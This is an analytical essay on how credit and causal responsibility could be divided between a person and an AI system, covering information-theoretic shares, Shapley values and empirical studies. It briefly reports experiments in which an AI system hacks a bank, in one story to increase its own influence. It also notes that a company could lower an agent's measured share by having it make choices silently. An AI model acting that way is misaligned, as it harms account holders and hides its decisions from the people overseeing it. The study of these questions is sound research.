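Weitze also points out that people often ask for shares when they should be solving a decision problem. A director deciding whether to pay for the AI system needs to know that it would raise the number of people reached from 2,000 to 20,000, and what else the money could be used for. The width of the range doesn't affect that decision.

### Two assassins and a bean dish

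Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues more generally that causal contributions only appear to come in degrees. The paper discusses war, where some writers argue that civilians are not legitimate targets because they contribute too little to an unjust war. That argument assumes that causal contributions do come in degrees.

Her main puzzle involves two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. In one version, either bullet alone would have been enough to kill. In another, both were needed. If contribution means how close a cause came to being *necessary*, each assassin contributed more when both bullets were needed, because removing either would have saved the victim. If it means how close a cause came to being *sufficient*, each contributed more when one bullet was enough.

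Formal measures also depend on this choice. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is based on necessity, so each assassin scores 1/2 when one bullet was enough and 1 when both were needed. The Shapley value gives each assassin 1/2 in both cases. It avoids the conflict by averaging, but averaging does not itself justify giving the two criteria equal weight.

*Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio's own summary of the argument, uses a bean dish as an example. The cook picks black beans as the larger ingredient, though any beans in the pantry would have done, and adds cilantro, which nothing could replace. Sartorio sees no principled way to say which contributed more overall. She concludes that the question makes no sense and that each ingredient is just one of the causes that jointly produced the dish.

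The example works partly because it compares the black beans with other beans but the cilantro with nothing. If the alternative to the beans were no beans at all, they would be at least as necessary to a bean dish as the cilantro. A capable AI system with many equally capable rivals is in the same position as the beans, since it does much of the work but the charity could easily replace it. Part of Sartorio's conflict is therefore Sober's problem about alternatives, and stating the alternatives removes that part. It doesn't remove the conflict between the two versions of the shooting, because the alternative in both is an assassin who doesn't fire.

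### Three authors and the variety of measures

Baron and colleagues add that necessity and sufficiency are only two of many candidate measures of contribution. Others include the energy a cause transfers, the strength of its power to produce the effect, and its closeness to the effect in time. Closeness in time would always make the executor more of a cause than the goal-setter, because the executor acts later.

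Courts, moralists and scientists reasonably treat some causes as weightier than others. The usual argument for degrees of causation is that this practice would otherwise make no sense. Baron and colleagues reply that we can always base these judgements on some other quantity, which they call cutting out the middleman. Suppose two people pour the same amount of poison towards a lake, but nearly all of one person's poison evaporates before reaching it. We can say that the other person caused more pollution without adding that he was more of a cause of it. Similarly, if someone explains "more of a cause" by saying that an act was more necessary, we can base the judgement on necessity directly.

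Skipping degrees of causation as an intermediate step shows only that we can do without them. To show that we should, the paper uses its own authorship as an example. Suppose author A had the guiding idea but did almost no work, B put in the most hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and C wrote most of the words. A scores highest on necessity, B on time and C on text. Each fact matters for a different purpose. The others may be most grateful to A, for instance, and still expect her to do the rewriting. Choosing one of these facts as *the* degree of causation would suggest that it matters more than the rest in every context.

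Nor, they argue, can we combine the facts into an overall ranking. They rely on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about combining voters' preferences, with each kind of contribution in the role of a voter. The theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can always produce a complete and consistent ranking while also meeting three conditions:

- If every kind of contribution puts A ahead of B, so does the overall ranking.
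- The order of A and B does not depend on where C stands.
- No single kind of contribution always decides the outcome.

A majority rule can fail to rank the contributors. Suppose they rank A, B, C on necessity, B, C, A on hours and C, A, B on text. Then A beats B on two of the three measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so nobody comes first overall.

This argument has less force for one person and one AI system. Arrow's theorem requires at least three things to rank, and with only two parties, a majority vote among the measures cannot produce a cyclic ranking. The problem returns if we add a third party, such as a subcontractor or the company that trained the system. The theorem also uses only rankings. If we know that one party spent ten hours and another spent one, we could convert all contributions into common units and add them up, but we would have to decide how many hours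 a guiding idea is worth.

### Defending degrees

Demirtas replies to the objection that causation can't come in degrees because something either is a cause or isn't. He points out that a belief either is or isn't justified, yet some beliefs are better justified than others. In one example, an orchard needs 1,000 apples to fill an order, and Billy picks 400 while Suzy picks 600. The orchard could not have filled the order without both of them, but more of it depended on Suzy. He offers similar readings for theories that explain causation by energy transfer or by probability. A strong person transfers more energy to a heavy table than the two people at the other end do, and a heavy rainstorm raises the probability of a car accident more than slightly outdated glasses do.

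The orchard example shows that some joint causes can have shares, because apples, like bricks, add up. Lewontin never denied this. Demirtas himself notes that it is hard to see how to divide a killing into portions, and suggests that other counterfactual measures or a mixed theory could handle such cases. The joint 9,000 people in the delivery example are similarly hard to divide, because no particular 4,500 of them depended on the director alone.

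Alex Kaiserman, whose view Baron and colleagues discuss, separates causing from contributing. If Bob and Alice surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to the surrounding. Similarly, a director and an AI system may contribute different amounts to a delivery even though neither caused it more than the other. The distinction explains how contributions can come in degrees even if causing is all or nothing, but it doesn't provide a way to measure them. We could measure how much of the circle around the tree each person covered, but the delivery has no such segments.

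Braham and van Hees offer a measure that does not use segments. Roughly, a party is more of a cause if it belongs to more of the combinations that brought the outcome about. Suppose two AI systems carry out the director's order at once and either would have been enough. The director with either system is then one such combination, which makes two in total. She belongs to both and each system belongs to one, so she counts for twice as much as either system. The measure handles duplicate causes well, but with a single director and a single AI system there is only one combination. Both parties belong to it, so the measure rates them equally, however much each would have achieved alone.

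Other defenders question how much the measures really differ. *Consilience in Causation* finds that popular measures of causation almost always combine sufficiency and necessity, usually as a difference or a ratio, and that some are mathematically identical, although their inventors didn't realise it. The measures are therefore less varied than they seem, though they still differ in how they combine the two. Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, accepts that the criteria may be incommensurable but still defends degrees of causation.

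Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, make the most direct reply to Sartorio and to Baron and colleagues. They argue that degrees of causation don't have to be unique to be useful. Nutrition researchers disagree about how to score a diet, but their scores still help people eat better, and scientists agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease. Someone with diabetes who wants to know why their blood sugar fell on Tuesday can ask how much exercise affected the probability, timing or severity of the fall. Each of these measures can guide a different precaution.

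They argue that degrees of causation matter most when there are many causes. A British government map of obesity shows 108 factors and about 300 links between them but not their strengths, so it is little help in deciding where to start. In experiments covering 16 kinds of decision, people chose better when they saw only the cause most relevant to the decision than when they saw a complex causal model. With the most complex models, they did no better than with no information.

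Illari and colleagues also dispute Baron and colleagues' account of the psychology. In many experiments, people place causes in the middle of a scale from "not a cause" to "cause". Baron and colleagues suggest that these people are unsure whether something was a cause. But in one study of businesses that dumped waste, some participants were 100% confident that a business was a weak cause.

In other experiments, when winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads. When either would have been enough and both occur, they rate the heads higher, as the more likely event. This pattern is good evidence that people have a graded concept of causation and use it consistently. It is weaker evidence that the ratings measure something in the event itself, since the ratings change with how probable each cause was beforehand.

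Illari and colleagues agree with the sceptics that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility. Baron and colleagues, in turn, accept that general causes can differ in degree, as when smoking is compared with obesity as a cause of heart disease. They also describe the quantities behind the rival measures as real features of the world. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether to call any of these quantities a degree of causation than about which quantities exist.

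### One number or any number

The arguments from variety are objections to using a single number for overall contribution. There may be no correct answer to whether a tall, thin man is bigger overall than a short, heavy man, but each has a height and a weight. Likewise, Sartorio's and Baron and colleagues' arguments do not cast doubt on the statement that the delivery would have reached 18,000 fewer people without the AI system. They are objections to presenting that figure, or a Shapley share, as *the* contribution without saying what it measures.

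Lewontin and Sober have the stronger argument, because it still applies after everyone has agreed on what to measure. Suppose the director and the company behind the AI system agree to count people reached and to compare the results with and without each party. They will agree on all four results and on how much each party contributes on its own. No further fact about the delivery determines how to divide the remaining 9,000. They can adopt an equal split in a contract, and may have good reasons for it, but the resulting 29% depends on their rule as much as on the delivery.

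When much of a single result is joint, the argument rules out a percentage meant to describe that result by itself. It doesn't rule out the figures used to calculate the percentage, or the range. The argument is also much weaker when the combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects. If the director and the AI system had reached 12,000 people together instead of 20,000, the joint part would have been 1,000 out of a gain of 11,000, and every permitted division would have given the director between 9% and 18%.

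## How the description of the outcome changes the shares

The director and the company behind the AI system could agree to count the people a delivery reached, since a charity has an obvious reason to care about that number. In the basic charity case, however, they would first have to agree on what the outcome is. The charity might tell its donors only that the aid went north. An auditor might record the region, the delivery plan and the name of the AI system's budget file. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give the director very different shares of the delivery.

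### Four descriptions of one delivery

Suppose the AI system picks the file name at random from 1,024 possible names, and nobody cares which one it picks. That choice settles log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The chain rule then gives these shares:

| What the outcome includes | Total | Director's share | AI system's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 2 bits | 100% | 0% |
| Region and plan | 5 bits | 40% | 60% |
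| Region, plan and file name | 15 bits | 13% | 87% |
| Plan only | 3 bits | 0% | 100% |

The director settles 2 bits in every row that includes the region, and only the total changes. A company that wanted to advertise its AI system's contribution could therefore raise the system's share by letting it make more arbitrary choices. To reassure regulators, the company could instead have the system number its files in order, which would raise the director's share from 13% to 40% without giving her any more control. The random codes in Amin and colleagues' experiments raised the prompt writer's share because of the same weakness.

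The degree of responsibility also depends on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is only that aid reached the north, the AI system's choice of plan 5 scores 0, because the aid would have gone north under any plan. If the outcome includes the plan, that choice scores 1. The director's choice of region scores 1 either way, and adding file names to the description can't lower it, because these scores are not shares of a total. Similarly, adding file names raises the AI system's empowerment from 3 bits to 13 and leaves the director's at 2.

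### A director who usually picks the north

Now leave out the file names and suppose the north has the greatest need in most months. The director picks it 97% of the time and each of the other regions 1% of the time. She reads the same reports and weighs them in the same way as before, but the entropy of her choice falls from 2 bits to

0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂ 100 ≈ 0.24 bits

The plan still settles 3 bits, so her share drops from 40% to 0.24/3.24, or 7.5%.

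Her share of the credit for an individual delivery depends on the region she picks. When she picks the north, her choice accounts for 0.04 of the delivery's 3.04 bits of surprise, or 1.4%. When she picks the south, it accounts for 6.64 of 9.64 bits, or 69%. She has therefore lost almost all her credit in a typical month, but she gets more credit than the AI system when she makes a rare change of region.

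People who already expected the north learn little from the director's decision, but that shows how unsurprising the decision was, not how much she contributed to the outcome. A director who drew regions at random with these odds would get the same 7.5%, as with the AI system that rolled a die for its plan.

The measure needs these probabilities. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths et al., 2015) likewise shows that a closely related quantity in biology is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. An analyst could treat all the director's options as equally likely, whatever she usually does, and her contribution would again be 2 bits, but the result would then depend on how the analyst lists the options. If the list divides the north into five districts and keeps the other three regions whole, the director has eight options, which give her 3 bits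 and a share of 50%.

### Counting only what someone cares about

The obvious remedy is to leave out the file names, because nobody cares about them. Kinney and Lombrozo defend a general version of this idea in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*. They suggest leaving out a detail if a person would pay nothing to learn it before deciding what to do. For example, suppose one brand of cigarettes causes slightly more lung cancer than the others. Someone who wants to avoid lung cancer should not smoke at all, so they can ignore the brand even though it affects the risk.

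Nobody would pay to learn the file name, so the director's share returns to 40%. But people who care about different things still get different shares:

- *A donor* who cares only about the region gives the director 100%.
- *An inspector* who checks only the delivery method gives her 0%.
- *A northern villager* cares whether aid comes and, if it does, whether it comes as a mobile clinic. If half the plans are clinics, the villager distinguishes three outcomes: no aid (probability 3/4), a clinic (1/8) and some other aid (1/8). These have 1.06 bits of entropy, of which the director settles 0.81 and the AI system 0.25, so her share is 76%.

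In a reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, the philosopher James Woodward finds the proposal mostly plausible but doubts that there is one correct standard for how much detail to give up. He also describes a case where leaving out detail loses almost no relevant information. The temperature and pressure of a thin gas give almost as much information about its other large-scale properties as the positions and speeds of its molecules do. Whatever their interests, people who want to predict those properties can ignore the molecules.

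If the outcome is people's health, file names are like the molecules, because changing a file name doesn't affect anyone's health. An analyst can then leave them out on factual grounds. Delivery plans may matter, since a clinic and a voucher may have different effects on health. So once people have chosen an outcome, the facts can show that some details don't affect it.

Choosing the outcome still gives power to whoever speaks for the people concerned, and the timing of the choice also matters. Suppose a newspaper found a patient's name in a file name. A list of concerns written after the scandal would include file names and so give the AI system a large share of the outcome, whereas a list written before it would probably have left them out.

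### Matching the cause to the effect

Philosophers of science have looked for a standard that depends less on anyone's interests. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that pecks at anything red sees a scarlet object and pecks. "It was red" seems a better explanation than "it was scarlet", because any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls this virtue proportionality, meaning that changes in the cause should correspond to changes in the effect, without irrelevant detail. He distinguishes it from specificity, which is how finely a cause controls its effect. For example, changing a stretch of DNA has a distinct effect on an organism, while disturbing the machinery that reads DNA has broad effects.

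Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, express both ideas in bits. For a cause C, which an experimenter sets from outside, and an effect E:

- proportionality = I(C; E) / H(C, E)
- specificity = I(C; E) / H(E)

H(C, E) is the joint entropy of the cause and the effect. Proportionality is 1 when each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, and it falls if either contains detail that the other lacks. Specificity falls only if the effect contains detail that the cause doesn't determine. In the basic charity case, the specificity of the region for the outcome is 2/5, which is the same quantity as the director's information share.

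Biologists have a similar dispute over shares, about whether genes are more specific causes than other parts of the cell. Griffiths and colleagues raised several difficulties for the claim that genes are more specific, but Weber (2017) argues in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that these difficulties can be answered.

Proportionality can be used to fit the description of a cause to an outcome, but someone has to supply the outcome, and that choice determines whether the file name belongs in the cause. Suppose the outcome is the region and the plan. If we describe the AI system's choice as a plan, its proportionality is 3/5, or 0.6. If we describe it as a plan and a file name, the extra 10 bits of irrelevant detail lower the figure to 3/15, or 0.2. By this standard, we should leave the file name out of the cause. But if the outcome includes the file name, the plan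 alone scores 0.2 and the plan with the file name scores 13/15, or 0.87, so we should include it.

We could instead use proportionality to choose the description of the outcome too. The director's choice has a proportionality of 1 with "which region received aid", as does the AI system's choice with "which plan was used". Each party could therefore cite a perfect score in favour of the description that gives it a 100% share.

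Gebharter and Eronen show that the effect and the probabilities also determine whether a broad or a detailed description of a cause fits better. One of their numerical examples applies to the charity if two of the four regions are on the coast. If the outcome is only whether aid went to the coast, "coast or interior" has a proportionality of 1 and the exact region has 0.5. If the outcome is the exact region, the two figures are reversed.

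They also argue that proportionality is a poor measure of causal power because it is symmetric, reflecting what the effect reveals about the cause as much as what the cause reveals about the effect. They prefer to measure causal power by specificity. However, describing a cause in more detail never lowers its specificity, so specificity gives no reason to leave the file name out of the description of the AI system's choice.

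Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, finds that one can also get the answer one wants by choosing the alternatives. If the only alternative to scarlet is cyan, a greenish blue, then scarlet matches pecking perfectly and cyan matches not pecking, so proportionality no longer favours "red" over "scarlet". Requiring the alternatives to cover every possibility makes the cause too broad. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain, so the best cause would become "a red object or food or tickling or electrical stimulation", which no scientist would offer as an explanation.

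The director and the AI company could also change the shares by choosing which alternative to compare the outcome with. The outcome (north, plan 5) depends entirely on the region if it is compared only with (south, plan 5), and entirely on the plan if it is compared only with (north, plan 6). Sober's warning that shares depend on alternatives from outside the case applies here even though both parties agree on everything that happened.

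### Choosing the goals in advance

A third remedy is to settle the list before anyone knows the result, as Heitzig and Potham's measure of power already requires. With the four regions as goals, the director keeps her 2 bits of power however many file names the AI system uses. This holds even if she picks the north 97% of the time, because capability does not depend on how often she pursues each goal.

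The charity's trustees could similarly decide in January to count only the region and whether aid arrives within a month when measuring contribution. Neither party could then redefine the outcome after a scandal or a success. This list wouldn't solve the problem of the predictable director, because the information share also depends on the probability of each choice.

Anyone who writes the list can still favour one side. Dividing the north into five districts that the director can choose between raises her power from 2 bits to 3, and a company could raise its AI system's power by listing file names as goals. It therefore makes sense for the list to be written by people who will get neither credit nor blame, preferably with advice from those who receive the aid. Even an impartial list may omit something that turns out to matter, such as whether a file name contains the patient's name. The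 trustees could add the missing item for future deliveries, but changing the list for past ones would remove the main benefit of setting it in advance.

### Tracing who introduced each requirement

Real conversations with AI systems rarely start with a fixed list of goals. People ask for something vague, see a draft and discover what they want. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a tool called CoTrace that follows this process. It represents a goal as a desired result, such as a day's itinerary in Manhattan, together with requirements that someone could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". Language models carry out most of the analysis:

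1. They split each message into small actions and label each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither.
2. They list the requirements and record who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. They look for earlier actions that influenced each requirement and score the influence from 1 to 5.
4. The tool adds up the scores for each party and each role.

CoTrace counts both direct and indirect influence. If a user writes "keep it under $100", the user's influence is direct. If the AI system's draft includes a long walk and the user then asks for less walking, the user created the requirement but the draft indirectly influenced it. In a sample of 30 requirements created by users, 60% arose this way, after the AI system had supplied a draft, some context or a plan.

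Kim and colleagues applied the tool to 638 logged conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Across the four kinds of task, people did 75–89% of the goal-shaping and AI systems did 96–99% of the execution. The AI systems rarely set the overall aim, but they contributed more to the smaller goals within it and most to individual requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. They often added technical constraints and checks that users seldom mentioned.

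As in the charity case, the person's share is highest for a broad description of the outcome and falls as the description gets more detailed. Here, though, the details include things people may care about, such as whether a program checks its input for errors.

Kim and colleagues then compared these chats with logs of people working with AI agents, which could use tools without sending a message first. The agents introduced a much smaller share of the requirements:

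| Task | AI system's share in chats | AI system's share with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals even though they act more independently. But CoTrace counts only requirements that someone states. If an agent excludes incomplete records from an analysis without saying so, it determines part of the outcome, but its score does not increase.

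Their own simulations make this explanation more likely. When they required an AI system to send a message before using any tool, its share of the requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. Without that rule, 70.8% of its messages after using a tool only reported what it had done. The rule may have led the system to propose more, but it also made the system state choices it would otherwise have made silently. A company could therefore lower its agent's measured share by having it explain less, even though a user who wants control would need it to explain more.

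The AI system's share of the requirements also depends on the user's instructions, rising from 31% to 70% when a simulated user gave only vague preferences. This is a better result for the measure, since vague instructions leave the AI system more to decide. In the simulations, the number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

### What users noticed

Ten people also used CoTrace to examine their own conversations with an AI system, in which they had planned a day out for visiting parents. They rated each party's contribution on a five-point scale before and after seeing the analysis. On average, their rating of their own part in carrying out the task fell by 1.8 points, and their rating of the AI system's part rose by 0.5.

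Participants' average ratings for shaping the goal hardly changed, rising 0.2 points for themselves and falling 0.4 for the AI system. Individual changes were larger but went in both directions, and a typical participant changed the AI system's rating by 1.6 points. Nine of the ten said the tool had made them notice something new, and several were surprised by how much the AI system had decided without being told.

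Kim and colleagues' study is weak evidence about people in general because its ten participants were frequent AI users planning a familiar kind of trip. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings towards the scores on the screen. One participant objected that the tool gave no credit for the mental work of choosing between the AI system's suggestions. A director who reads eight proposals carefully and approves one could make the same complaint.

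### A different judge, a different count

The most serious limitation is that a language model decides what counts as a requirement. One of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that more than 90% of the tool's goals, requirements and influence labels were correct. The main findings on who shapes goals also held when the researchers added random errors to 30% of the labels.

A judge that consistently divides the conversation more finely is a bigger threat than random errors. Kim and colleagues gave the same list of actions to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It found about 2.7 times as many requirements as their usual judge, GPT-5.2, and attributed 77% of them to the AI system, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. A stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with GPT-5.2 much more closely, so the small model was probably just a poor judge in many cases.

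Even two good judges could assign different shares, because a conversation isn't already divided into requirements. Suppose a user states three requirements and the AI system adds one, that the route should suit people who tire easily. The user's share of the requirements is then 75%. If another judge splits the AI system's requirement into six, covering benches, lifts, taxis and so on, the user's share falls to 33%.

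The logged conversations are also old. The models that Kim and colleagues could identify in the chats were GPT-4, GPT-4o and versions of Gemini up to 2.5, and the agents used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current agents can work for much longer without asking anything, so they probably settle many more details that users don't state. The 75–89% figure is not an estimate for these newer agents.

### What the facts can settle

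Once people agree on the outcome, the probabilities and the causal model, they can calculate how many bits each choice settles. Someone who doubts the causal link between the delivery plan and people's health can test it by varying the plan and measuring the health of the people served. Records can help with the probabilities by showing how often the director picks each region, although she and the company may still disagree about which years to include.

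No experiment can show that the outcome ought to include the plan. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants read the same logs of students using an AI system for an assignment. They broadly agreed on how the students had used it, but one gave a student 0 while the other left that student's score at 100. Neither changed a grade after seeing CoTrace's analysis. They needed a rule about what the assignment was supposed to test, and they could not get one from the logs.

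People who can't agree on how to describe the outcome can still report each level of detail separately. In the basic charity case with file names, the director settles all 2 bits of the region, none of the 3 bits of the plan and none of the 10 bits of the file name. Adding or removing the file names does not change the other two figures, so neither party can use trivial details to hide who chose the region. Combining the levels into a single percentage requires a weight for each. Counting every bit equally is one possible weighting, and it gives the file name five times the weight of the region.

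## Whether originating the goal counts for more than carrying it out

Even if file names are left out of the count, the director could object to counting every bit equally. In the basic charity case, she settles 2 of the delivery's 5 bits and the AI system settles 3, but she decided its purpose. If each bit of the goal counts w times as much as a bit of the plan, her share is 2w/(2w + 3). That is 40% when w is 1, 57% when it is 2 and 67% when it is 3.

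### Ends and the means that serve them

The argument for a higher weight is that the executor's choices serve an end it did not choose. Plan 5 makes sense only as a way of helping the north, but the director chose the north for reasons unrelated to plan 5. If a flood had ruled out plan 5, a competent AI system would have switched to another plan, and the aid would still have gone north. If she had chosen the south, the system would have put all its effort there. The result therefore matches her goal across many changes of circumstance, and a better AI system makes the match closer.

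However, carrying out a goal often counts for more than setting it. Almost anyone could set the goal of curing a disease, and nearly all of the achievement lies in finding the cure. Somebody can also commit a crime in pursuit of a harmless goal.

Whether a goal is an end or a means also depends on whose point of view we take. Helping the north is an end for the AI system, but for the director it may be a means of reducing child deaths. The AI system also sets ends for others, such as when it tells a subcontractor to open three clinics. Anyone writing a rule that gives extra weight to ends would have to specify whose ends count.

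The director may also announce a goal she did not originate, for example if the AI system keeps emphasizing the north in its reports until she picks it. But the system would still have followed her instruction if she had said "south", so the argument about changing circumstances applies to her as much as before. That argument supports giving weight to the party whose instructions the executor follows, even if another party had the idea first.

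### What the formulas leave out

None of the standard formulas has a term for choosing a goal. If the director and the AI system swap jobs, she picks one of eight delivery plans and the system picks one of four regions. Both still have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. Her empowerment and her part of the outcome's information rise from 2 bits to 3, but only because there are more plans than regions, and with eight of each the swap would change none of these measures.

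The formulas for capability and goal revelation treat a goal only as a set of states to reach or a label for an observer to guess. Someone who got a goal from an advertisement therefore scores the same as someone who thought of it alone.

The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues come closest to a weight for originating the goal, since they can favour either root causes or immediate ones. But they weight parties by causal order, and the party that acts first may not be the one that sets the goal. Suppose an IT department chose payment software that works badly in the south, and this led the director to prefer the north. Favouring root causes would then favour the department, even though it chose only a means.

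Even for causal order, the right weighting is uncertain. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a model of bicycle rentals in which the season affects the temperature. Root-cause weighting gives the season full credit for its effect through temperature, while ordinary weighting does not. The paper concludes that the better explanation may depend on the context. Root-cause weighting may be preferable when the order in time is clear, but ordinary weighting is much less sensitive to errors in the causal model.

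Kim and colleagues' CoTrace separates shaping a goal from executing it and counts indirect influence on goals, but it adds up the scores for both roles in the same way.

### A region that the AI system suggested

Many directors would ask the AI system for a recommendation before choosing. Suppose it suggests each region equally often. The director accepts 90% of its suggestions and otherwise picks evenly among the other three regions. Each region still receives aid a quarter of the time, so the goal still has 2 bits of entropy. For someone who knows the suggestion, the remaining uncertainty is

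0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 30 ≈ 0.63 bits

About 1.37 of the goal's 2 bits therefore come from the suggestion and 0.63 from the director. If the AI system also chooses the plan, its share of the whole delivery rises from 60% to 87%, and the director's falls from 40% to 13%.

If she accepts 25% of the suggestions, her choice is independent of them and she gets credit for all 2 bits. Her part shrinks as she accepts more, to 1.79 bits at 50% and 0.10 bits at 99%.

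The split also depends on which party comes first in the calculation:

| Order | AI system's suggestion | Director's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion first | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| Director's choice first | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.69 | 1.31 |

(All figures are in bits.)

Counting the suggestion first better shows where the goal came from, because the director usually chooses what was suggested, and counting her choice first would credit her with everything she copied. If she accepts every suggestion, counting the suggestion first gives the suggestion all 2 bits, as root-cause weighting does in Kelen and colleagues' example of two identical variables.

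But the 1.37 bits belong to the AI system only if she accepts its suggestions because it made them. The system might instead be good at predicting what she already wants. If it predicted her preferred region correctly 90% of the time and she always picked that region anyway, the records would look the same. Replacing the suggestions with random ones would distinguish the two cases. If she kept choosing the regions she preferred, the suggestions contributed nothing and all 2 bits are hers.

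Her 0.63 bits are the same whether she rejects suggestions carefully or at random. Either way, she could have rejected any of them, so her degree of responsibility stays at 1 and her empowerment stays at 2 bits. Those two measures don't change when the idea comes from someone else.

### How far back to trace

If the director must share credit with the AI system that made the suggestion, the system may have to share its credit with whatever produced the suggestion. The system's suggestions came from training that developers designed and that may have used earlier users' choices.

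Suppose many charities use different versions of the system, and training left each version with a default region, equally likely to be any of the four. Each version suggests its default 90% of the time and otherwise one of the other three regions. The default then matches the final goal about 81% of the time, and the chain rule gives these results:

| Where the tracing stops | Training | AI system in use | Director |
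|---|---|---|---|
| The director's choice | – | – | 2 |
| The suggestion | – | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| The training | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

(All figures are in bits.)

The director's contribution stays at 0.63 bits when the analysis goes back from the suggestion to the training, because the training affects her only through the suggestion. The AI system's contribution falls by almost three quarters. Janzing and colleagues accept that any measure that separates what a party adds from what it inherits must change in this way.

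Suppose instead that the developer makes the north the default in every version. Aid then goes north 81% of the time, but the training contributes zero bits because it never varies. The goal's total entropy falls to 0.99 bits, of which the system in use contributes 0.36 and the director 0.63. A developer who steered every charity towards the same region would get no credit or blame on this measure, although a different default would have redirected most of the aid.

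*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids choosing a single stopping point. In its example, the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, both of which wet the pavement and make it slippery. An analyst who stops at the immediate causes gives the season no credit, while one who traces the effect back to its source gives the season all the credit. Wang and colleagues call each stopping point a boundary and assign credit to the links between causes instead of to the causes themselves. The credit crossing any boundary adds up to the whole effect, and a link's credit is the same whichever boundary the analyst uses.

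Suppose a change in training made the AI system suggest the north instead of the south, and the director accepted. On this method, the link from training to the suggestion carries the whole change, and so does the link from the suggestion to her choice. The whole change passed through both the developer and the director, so adding their two figures together would count it twice. The method shows the route an influence took, but anyone who wants one share for each party still has to choose a boundary.

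The director's choices could also be traced to earlier causes. Her preference for the north may come from her upbringing, a colleague or a newspaper article. If a goal belonged only to a party whose choice had no earlier cause, nobody would originate one. An analysis that traces the AI system's suggestion back to its training but treats the director's rejections as wholly her own is therefore biased in her favour before any calculation starts.

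In practice, how far back to trace a goal's origin depends on what people want to change. A charity deciding whether to switch off an AI's recommendations can stop at the AI's suggestion, but a regulator comparing developers has to go back at least to training.

### Who chose the goal in a bank hack

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments to test whether ordinary people give extra weight to the party that chose the goal. When participants in the first experiment explained their ratings of the user and the AI system that hacked bank accounts, 26% of the explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

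The second experiment divided about 160 people into three groups, each with a different story:

- *The user chooses the goal and the means*: he tells the AI system to make money by breaking into accounts at a named bank.
- *The user chooses the goal and the AI system chooses the means*: he asks only for money, and the system decides to hack the bank.
- *The AI system chooses both*: he mentions that he wants funds for his political projects. The system infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to hack the bank.

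The average ratings, again out of 100, were:

| Who chose what | User as cause | AI system as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose goal, AI system chose means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI system chose goal and means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Moving the choice of means from the user to the AI system lowered the user's causal rating by about 31 points, and moving the choice of goal as well lowered it by only 3 more. None of the ratings differed significantly between the story in which the AI chose only the means and the one in which it also chose the goal. This included the ratings of how foreseeable the loss was and how likely it would have been without each party. In these stories, then, who originated the goal seems to have had little effect on the ratings.

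With just over 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points. The user also played a part in the third story, because his remark about needing funds set off the AI system's behaviour. Most importantly, the crime in both stories lay in the means, hacking a bank, and not in the innocent request for money, so people who were looking for the wrongdoer had little reason to care who wanted the money. A better test of the director's argument would put the harm, or the benefit, in the goal and make the means unremarkable.

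### Swapping, adding and splitting the parties

In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the instruction and a person hacked the bank. The fourth added the AI system's developer, and the fifth described the system as two components, a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. Each experiment recruited 160 people. The table gives the average causal ratings for the versions in which the executor chose the hacking:

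| Story | Party that set the goal | Party that hacked the bank | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| User instructs AI system | 51 | 80 | – |
| AI system instructs person | 27 | 93 | – |
| User instructs AI system, with developer | 38 | 73 | Developer: 82 |
| User instructs AI system in two parts | 25 | 78 (tool) | Language model: 69 |

A person who asked for money scored 51 as a cause, but an AI system that gave the same instruction scored 27. A person who ordered an AI system to hack the bank scored 82, and an AI system that ordered a person to do it scored 56, a similar gap. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI system as less autonomous. A person can refuse an order, so whoever gives it has less control over what follows.

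The developer in the table had skipped safety tests that might have caught the problem. Participants rated this developer about as high as the AI system, even though the developer was further from the theft. They were therefore willing to trace the cause back beyond the user's request, at least to someone negligent. The user's rating fell from 51 to 38, even though this story also said he had left the system unsupervised while he went shopping. The AI system's rating did not change significantly.

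Splitting the AI system had a larger effect, halving the user's causal rating even though he did nothing different. Participants seem to have spread responsibility over more parties and left less for him, although nobody had asked them to divide a fixed total. The split made little difference when the user had ordered the hacking himself, and his rating was then 89.

### Instigators, advisers and gears

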